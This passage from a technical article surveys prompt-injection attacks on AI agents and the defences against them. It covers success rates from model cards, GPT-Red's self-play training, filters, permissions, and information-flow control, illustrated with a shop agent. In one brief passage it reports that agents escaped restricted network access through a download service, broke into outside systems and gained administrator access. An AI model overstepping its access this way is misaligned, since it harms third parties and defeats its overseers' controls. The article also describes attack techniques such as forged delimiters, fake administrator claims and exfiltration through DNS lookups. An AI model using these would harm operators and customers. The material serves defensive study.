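After 100 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, for an overall success rate of 63%. This invented split matches the measured figures almost exactly. The real scenarios probably vary more gradually, and "completely safe" here means only that 100 attempts were not enough.

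Anthropic's results for graphical interfaces show the same unevenness. In July, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in a single scenario, where the attacker's success rate was 7.5%. If the risk had been equal everywhere, about nine scenarios should have had at least one success.

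The results for Opus 4.6 probably have the same explanation. The formula predicts that an attacker with a 17.8% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed within 50 attempts. But the success rates within 200 attempts were 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14. If this was the same set of 14 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in three of them without safeguards and in six with safeguards.

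The success rate can also rise more slowly over repeated attempts when the attempts are similar. If an attacker keeps sending slight variations on a text that the model detects, the hundredth is little more likely to work than the first. The measured rate would then jump when the attacker found a better idea.

An average over many scenarios can therefore mislead an operator in either direction. The shop runs only a few kinds of task. A persistent attacker might get nowhere if none of them is among the vulnerable ones, but has a much better chance than the average suggests if one of them is. The shop can find out which is the case only by testing its own agent on its own tasks.

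The unevenness does not protect operators as a group. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of victims is two, however unevenly the risk is spread. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker never needs to choose a particular user, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs a list of known attacks against a model. It is easy to run and repeat, and it allows a fair comparison between versions of a model. But developers can train on known attacks, so a model may pass by recognising them. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what failed and revises the attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

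Many tests fall between the two. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves with practice. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios. It then ran Shade unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade had therefore adapted to the scenarios and the older models, but not to the models being tested.

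Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The Fable 5.1 card gives results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios. "Probes" are safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model, with extended thinking | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
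| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Better training for the attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%, with no change to the model or the tasks. Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the original attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. With probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, and in 36 against Fable 5.1.

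Anthropic describes this as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Shade practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers don't usually know the details of the agent they are attacking, and repeated failures may alert the operator. But anyone who can build a copy of the agent can get some of the same practice without alerting the operator, and many coding agents are products that anyone can install.

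Some of the table's results also come from a model other than the one named. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests related to cyberattacks and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. In the test with the stronger Shade, it handled about 64%, and every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked.

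That record is impressive, but it covers only the requests that the classifier let through to Fable 5.1, which may have contained weaker attacks. Customers also use the whole system, including the older model. A safeguard meant to prevent help with hacking had made the product more exposed to another danger, and Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact. The same explanation does not account for the results of Opus 5 or Fable 5, since the stronger Shade also succeeded against those models directly.

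### Why comparisons between companies are uneven

On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude models have a large lead in resisting attacks. In the later version, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. Several features of the test make the exact size of the lead uncertain.

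A model's score depends partly on where the attacks came from. Participants in a competition adapt their attacks to the models they face, so those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan reuses the attacks in a benchmark. In July, Anthropic warned that, for this reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result was not directly comparable. The later card leaves out models that had been targets in the competition.

The models' safeguards may also have differed. Gray Swan tested Claude without Anthropic's defences against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such defences. This would tend to understate Claude's lead. On the other hand, Gray Swan gives developers that take part in its competitions the attacks that succeeded against their own models. A developer that trained on these attacks would have an advantage against later ones of the same style,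 although Gray Swan adds new scenarios to limit this.

The benchmark's contents also affect the figures. Opus 5's rate over 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% on the enlarged version, where it was also subject to the switch to Opus 4.8. That switch made almost no difference to other Claude models on this benchmark, so the added attacks were probably harder. Comparing one model's July figure with another's later figure would give a result wrong by a factor of two or more. Gray Swan also could not compare every model on every task. For example, Qwen 3.8 was not given the graphical tests, which produced most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1.

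Test runs can also be mislabeled. Gray Swan found that some runs marked "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking because a default setting had changed. After the correction, the original Shade's success rate against Opus 5 without thinking in graphical interfaces rose from 0.39% to 3.57%.

None of this is likely to account for a tenfold gap like the one between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models also had some of the lowest attack success rates in the public competition, where Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants could not choose targets by reputation. But small differences between companies mean little, and comparing percentages from different documents is unreliable. For example, Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt in the competition and 4.7% on the earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The competition counted failed first tries, however clumsy, while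 the benchmark used only strong attacks.

### The dispute over near-zero results

The July results led some commentators to suggest that the problem was nearly solved, at least for browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited the 0% success rate of attacks across 129 scenarios and contrasted it with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

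Willison raised the main objection in June 2026, before Opus 5 came out. He argued that a record of failed attempts does not guarantee that a better attacker will fail. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, has made the same argument.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which for large n is roughly

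p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 1,290 attempts, that is 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment are not independent, as the clustered successes against Opus 5 show. Counting each of the 129 environments once gives 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3%. So even if these were a fair sample of the environments in which browser agents operate, up to about 2% of similar environments could be vulnerable to the same attackers.

Willison and Fogel's objection goes further, because the calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. In July, Anthropic called its browser test adaptive. According to the card for Fable 5.1, whose test uses 110 environments, professional attackers developed the injections against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the newer models. For those models, it was closer to a fixed test. It shows that attacks that worked on an older model no longer work on a newer one with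 auto mode, but it doesn't show what the same attackers could achieve after a few weeks with the new system.

The optimistic reading still has some support. Auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks even when the model was weak, cutting their success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. An attack has to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions, which is harder than deceiving the model alone. The stronger Shade results do not contradict this, because they come from coding tasks with only the first kind of check. For an ordinary user whose attackers send the same crude text to everyone, a product that blocks every attack in such a test is much safer than one that fails a third of the time.

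An operator that could suffer a serious loss from one successful attack has less reason to rely on a measured success rate of zero. Opus 5 also looked close to safe on coding tasks in July, when the original Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and never succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The stronger version of Shade later succeeded at least once in each of the 40.

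## Training, marking and filtering as defences

Developers can lower these success rates by marking untrusted text so that the agent recognises it, by adding a filter that looks for injections, or by training the agent to resist attacks. All three rely on a model's judgement, and if an attack still succeeds, the shop's refund tool will pay out whatever the agent requests.

### Marking untrusted text

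Microsoft researchers proposed three marking methods, together called spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In each, software alters the untrusted text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey instructions in the altered text.

- Delimiting puts a chosen symbol before and after the text.
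- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that a complaint becomes "My^kettle^arrived^cracked".
- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The researchers tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without these defences, more than half of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the success rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

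Delimiters do worst partly because a model may overlook them, but an attacker can also forge them. If the shop puts double angle brackets around each ticket, a customer who learns this can type the closing pair in the middle of a ticket, and the rest will seem to come from outside it. Software can delete the brackets from incoming tickets. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest a character that Unicode reserves for private use, because ordinary text shouldn't contain it. But deleting exact copies of a marker may not be enough, since the role probes showed that models also respond to text that merely sounds like another speaker.

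The stronger methods have drawbacks. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, but it works poorly on some material, such as computer code. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse on encoded text because it made mistakes in decoding, although GPT-4 still performed well. Base64 encoding makes text about a third longer. The shop's agent would also have to restore the original text whenever it copied an address from a ticket into an order, a task that these tests of summaries and questions didn't cover.

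Marking can at best show the model where text came from. A ticket encoded in base64 to mark its source can still contain a statement that a manager approved a refund, and the model has to assess whether that is true.

### Filters and the base rate

A filter is a separate model that reads each tool result before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Operators like filters because they can add one without changing the agent. But nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

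Suppose 1 tool result in 10,000 is malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million results, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless, so

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The filter raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. If the shop's agent reads 2,000 results a day, staff will see about 20 false alarms a day and one real attack every five days. They will probably stop checking carefully well before the first real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

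Attacks may be even rarer. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 in a million web pages. At that rate, the same filter would raise roughly 1,260 false alarms for each correct one.

A second filter could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running it on what the first filter flagged would then leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. But two filters that learned from similar examples tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging any email that contains the word "urgent" and a request.

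The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. Discarding flagged tickets would leave 20 customers a day without a reply. Making the agent more cautious for the rest of the task does less harm, but it leaves the decision to the model that the filter was supposed to protect.

The 99% detection rate is also an average over some collection of attacks, and an attacker isn't obliged to choose from that collection.

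### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used automated attackers that revised their text in response to each defence, and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Two of the 12 dealt only with jailbreaks, and attacks on those succeeded at least 98% of the time. The table covers the other ten.

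| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prepared attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prepared attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
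| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also compared human attackers with an automated one on a subset of scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, while the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

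Many of the texts that got past the filters read like ordinary workplace notices. A filter that flagged them would also have to flag genuine notices, which would bring back false alarms. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

These percentages don't predict what would happen to the shop. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The attackers also saw the filters' confidence scores, which a customer filing a ticket would not. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their description of spotlighting mentions only delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advised against, so their result for spotlighting is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

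A later comparison found a similar but smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the seven defences, the success rate of the most effective attack on each rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But they ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable, so some of the increase comes from the choice of cases.

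Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson about training from image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Researchers got meaningful robustness only by generating new attacks throughout training. OpenAI has since tried this with language models on a very large scale.

### Training against GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and uses only internally. The company announced it in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. A typical round for indirect injection goes as follows:

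1. The training software selects a defender and a task, such as answering a question from a user's email.
2. It selects a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of one email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the result and revises it. After some number of tries it submits a final version.
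4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering text that an outsider couldn't reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place, and the software updates both models according to their rewards.

GPT-Red earns a reward when its final attack follows the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns one when it resists the attack and also completes the user's task. If resisting were enough, the defender could earn its reward every round by refusing to do anything.

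As the defenders learned to resist one approach, GPT-Red's success rate dropped until it found another. Early in training it made crude attempts to override the system message, and later it wrote text that imitated the defender's own reasoning. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made it search for attacks that worked on each one. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it does for a recent production model's reinforcement learning, which makes this the largest published training run of its kind for safety.

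OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human participants did so in 13%. Training explains only part of that gap, because GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it could write just one attack and did much better when it could test drafts on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues point out that people might think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

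OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included invented data that identified the sender as a trusted administrator.

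This is close to the shop's situation, in which the agent reads a claim of a manager's approval in a ticket and has no independent record to check it against. GPT-Red could also make its mistakes on a copy, where they would not be seen.

### How well the training worked

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, after using weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models. The results depend heavily on the test.

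| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attempts in the copy of the public competition | Under 4% |
| Successful attacks of kinds that OpenAI kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |
| Human attacks from the public competition | 0% |

The first figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. OpenAI also reports that direct injections imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. The company found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

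The results in the third row are much worse than the others, partly because OpenAI made those tests hard. For one of them, it ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. However, an attacker would also have good reason to use the stronger attacks. Another reason for the poor results is that grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of the tests.

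The 0.05% is impressive, but it was measured against GPT-Red, which also helped train GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-Red fails to find a kind of attack, that attack will be missing from both the training and the score. The last row uses attacks written by people, but for older models. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, attackers succeeded against Sol far more often.

GPT-Red also trained under restrictions that real attackers may not face. It could change only one tool result, or a few files, in each task, whereas a customer of the shop could file three tickets that support one another. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has trained less with images and with attacks spread over several turns.

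The figure for direct injections is a poor guide to indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% against 0.01%), though the ratio is rough because the tests differ. The indirect figure matters more for the shop's agent, because most of what it reads arrives through tools.

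In most of OpenAI's direct tests, as in its hierarchy training, the system message gives the model a clear rule to follow, such as never revealing a PIN. But an agent that reads a ticket has to use the order details in the ticket while ignoring any statements there about refund policy, often without a rule that mentions the particular trick.

Training a model to resist injections from one source can make it more vulnerable to injections from another. According to Anthropic's account, cited in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

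### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Automated attackers often reuse a few tricks, as GPT-Red did early on, and this can spoil the defender's training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack not included in either copy's training.

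| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of a new attack after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on many tasks with different wording, and an agent that trains on thousands of versions of one forged notice learns little about other attacks. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

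The final test used only 40 tasks, so the difference of 19 hijacked tasks against 11 could be partly chance. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested, which makes chance less likely. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the two collections came from different tools and probably differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment would train one model on a full collection and another on the same collection without the near-duplicates.

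He and colleagues, at the same three universities, had found something similar in June. They added RL-Hammer's attacks, most of which followed one of two templates, to an existing training set. Training on the larger set improved Qwen3-4B's resistance to familiar attacks, but the success rate of an unfamiliar kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

An attacker's repetition of the same techniques affects tests as well as training. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique more but evidently didn't explore it fully. A model that scores well against one strong attacker, such as GPT-Red, may therefore still be weak against a method that the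 attacker seldom tried.

One remedy is to reward an attacker for finding new techniques instead of new wordings. Zorz reported on a system called PIPETTE that does this and also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models with this training. Attackers that could revise their text around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after the training, up from 61.86%.

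The check on each action seems to matter. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attacks without the check, the model completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 61.9%, and an adaptive attacker succeeded 40.0% of the time. With the check, the model completed 54.6% and the attacker succeeded 27.5% of the time. The check is based on the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite.

It would help the shop less than these results suggest, because the staff member's request is broad. The check should catch the stalker's attempt, since looking up another customer's address doesn't help clear the ticket queue. But paying a refund does, so an agent that believes the forged approval could pass its own check and pay the $160.

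### What has held up

The defences that have lasted best combine methods and start with an extensively trained model. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes the safeguards on the company's Chrome extension at the release of Claude Opus 4.5. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic shows the model injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. Classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context, including text, images and deceptive buttons, and adjust the model's behaviour when they flag something. Anthropic had improved both the detection and the adjustment by that release. People also keep attacking the product to look for gaps.

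Anthropic tested the result with an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. About 1% of its attacks succeeded. This is a share of attacks, so the share of environments with at least one successful attack could be higher. Anthropic called 1% a meaningful risk and said prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". In the company's later browser tests, which used stronger models and an added check on proposed actions, the rate was zero or close to it.

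Anthropic also said then that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's 84% suggests that this is no longer true when the scenario and goal are fixed, although people may still be better at inventing new scenarios.

Training has also held up in tests by outsiders. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent work that Nasr and colleagues had used for several of their tests. The most successful attacker broke 84.1% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, but only 5 of 97 on Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Claude model. None of the four broke more than 6 on Haiku. Adaptive attacks in 2025 had succeeded at least 95% of the time against marking, sandwiching, MetaSecAlign and MELON.

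The two studies used different attackers and budgets, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Damianakis and Psounis wrote their attacks with a single open-weight model that they hadn't trained to attack. The stronger version of Shade showed how much an attacker's training can matter, and none of these four attackers was trained on the scale that GPT-Red was.

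## Enforcing limits outside the prompt

Limits enforced outside the prompt don't depend on the model's judgement, so the inseparability theorem doesn't apply to them, and they still hold when marking, filtering and training fail. Developers have four main ways to build these limits, and the stricter ones tend to block more legitimate work along with the attacks.

### Narrow permissions and credentials

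Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. For agents, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends replacing shared or long-lived passwords with short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and one service. The service that holds the data should check every request itself, and the credentials should stay out of the model's context.

Two of the shop's three limits can be enforced through permissions. A read-only login prevents the agent from changing settings or restarting a frozen program, so it no longer matters whether a restart counts as a settings change. For customer records, the ticket system can issue a token, or digital pass, that gives access only to the account of the customer who filed the ticket. When the stalker's ticket leads the agent to request another customer's address, the lookup tool blocks the request.

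The token protects customers only if the shop starts a new session for each ticket and gives that session a single token. If one session holds tokens for 31 customers, the stalker could still get the address of anyone else in the queue.

Permissions fail when an agent can get the same result another way. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for a common command that tests a connection. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, that command also looks up a web address, and an injection could make the agent use the lookup to send out secret keys.

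OpenAI's own agents found such a route with no attacker involved, during internal training and tests with some safeguards turned off. The agents had restricted network access, but they made outside requests through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The position paper attributes this partly to a lack of "complete mediation", which requires every route to a protected resource to pass through the check.

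Fixed permissions also can't account for circumstances. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web address, which is usually harmless but can leak confidential data if the address contains it. A fixed list has to either allow the site and risk that leak or block harmless requests as well.

### Rules checked in code before each call

The $100 limit needs a counter that all sessions share. If T is the customer's total for the day, the refund service can handle a request for r dollars as follows:

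1. Lock the customer's total, so that no other request can read or change it.
2. If T + r ≤ 100, pay the refund and set the total to T + r.
3. Otherwise, refuse.
4. Release the lock.

Security engineers call a component like this a reference monitor. A good one checks every action, can't be altered by the program it controls, and is small enough for someone to verify. A refund counter is very small, but most of what an agent does is harder to put into rules.

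The Progent system checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and updates as the agent works. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that most evidence for such defences came from fixed attacks. The same had been true of the filters and training methods that adaptive attackers later defeated. The researchers therefore attacked Progent's rule-writing, the only part of the system that relies on a model. Their injection presented the hostile action as a routine step that someone had already approved, so that the model would permit it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

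| Simulated work | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the test was weak. The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule-writer, and they tested only eight tasks from each kind of work with one attack template. They suspect that the attack's gentler wording, meant to deceive the rule-writer, also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not try an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions, the kind a rule checker is least able to stop.

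Many instructions are also hard to translate into rules. The position paper notes that a formal rule can't express "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive", and that existing systems usually let a model do the translation without checking the result. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent might renew the subscription to continue its work. The supplier and the amount could both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

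A model can make that kind of judgement, so some systems use one as the checkpoint. In AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, a second model reviews each proposed call. It is given the operator's instructions, the user's request and a short structured history, but not the untrusted text. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and average task performance fell by 1.45%. But the attacks were standard handwritten ones, and a model's judgement can be wrong in ways that a counter can't.

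The check can also run in the operating system's kernel, which handles every file access and network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that compares these operations with the user's request. Operators can add it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. Across four models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, with an average of 74.1%, and kept at least 96.8% of the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks. It would help the shop less with refunds, because at that level a $40 refund and a $400 refund are both messages to the same service.

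### Plans fixed before the agent reads

An injection works by changing what the agent does next, so a stricter design decides the next steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. Willison proposed an early version, often called the dual-model pattern. The model that plans and calls tools never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers under names such as "answer 1", and the planning model refers to them by name without seeing their contents.

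CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, extends this idea. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this against a policy before each tool call. Suppose a staff member asks the shop's agent to send the customer behind ticket 5512 an update on their order. The program might be:

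1. Fetch ticket 5512.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number.
3. Look up that order in the account that filed the ticket.
4. Send the order's status to that account.

A hostile ticket could make the quarantined model return the wrong order number. But it can't add a step that looks up someone else's address, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket.

Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, none of the injections CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. But CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Its developers showed that it can leak information through side channels, such as whether a program stops with an error. It also doesn't protect text that people read, so a hostile ticket could still distort a summary written for staff. Kashyap and colleagues add that operators can't fit CaMeL to an existing agent without rebuilding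 the software that runs the agent.

A fixed program works for the order update but not for a request to clear the queue, because the steps for clearing it depend on what the tickets contain. Two systems from 2026 are designed to keep some of the protection while giving the agent more freedom.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets an agent choose its own steps but has a separate planner, which sees only the user's request, list the calls that the request could need. Software then checks each of the agent's calls against the list. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers had told to obey any command in a tool's output, attack success fell from 72.8% to zero. Requiring an exact match also blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one set of tests and 38% in another, sometimes over a difference as small as that between "last_week" and "lastweek". Letting a model judge the mismatches cut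 these figures to about 1% and 3%. But that model also reads the agent's reasoning, which injected text may have shaped, so an adaptive attacker could try to influence its judgments that way.

In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent plans as it goes but sends a separate worker agent to read each tool result. The worker returns only the fields that the main agent requested, and software checks their format. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on a second benchmark. Without the system's other checks, the AgentDojo rate was still only 2.19%, so isolation accounted for most of the protection.

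Part of the benefit comes from keeping hostile text out of later steps. An early injection stays in the context and can affect each later decision. When Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on four-step tasks, injections that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those that arrived in the third.

### Tracking where data came from

Instead of fixing the steps in advance, software can let the agent plan freely and restrict its actions according to what it has read. Microsoft's FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too:

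trust(new) = trusted, if every input is trusted; otherwise untrusted

readers(new) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

The new value therefore takes the least trusted label among its inputs, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. The software applies these rules at each pass through the agent loop:

1. When a tool returns data, label the data according to its source.
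2. When the model produces text or requests a tool call, give that output the combined label of everything in the model's context, since nobody can tell which parts influenced it.
3. Before running the call, compare the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool.
4. If the labels satisfy the policy, run the call and label its result. Otherwise, block it.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An action with serious consequences requires trusted labels on both the call and its arguments. An action that sends data requires every recipient to be on the data's list of readers.

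The readers' list would stop the stalker even if the lookup tool had opened the other customer's record. Staff and the stalker may read the ticket, while staff and the victim may read the record. A reply based on both has the readers

{staff, stalker} ∩ {staff, victim} = {staff}

so the software won't send it to the stalker. It doesn't have to recognise the ticket as an attack.

If applied directly, these rules would make the whole context untrusted as soon as the agent read one ticket. FIDES delays this by borrowing from the dual-model pattern. It hides untrusted results in named variables, which the agent can copy into a message without reading. A quarantined model can answer questions about their contents, and the policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because one bit is too small to contain instructions.

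On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let through 21 with its policy checks turned off and none with them on. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every injection, so the checks provided the security. Hiding data in FIDES mainly recovered some of the usefulness that the checks had removed. In simulated office work, for example, the ordinary agent completed 75% of tasks without checks and 37% with them, while FIDES completed 59% with them.

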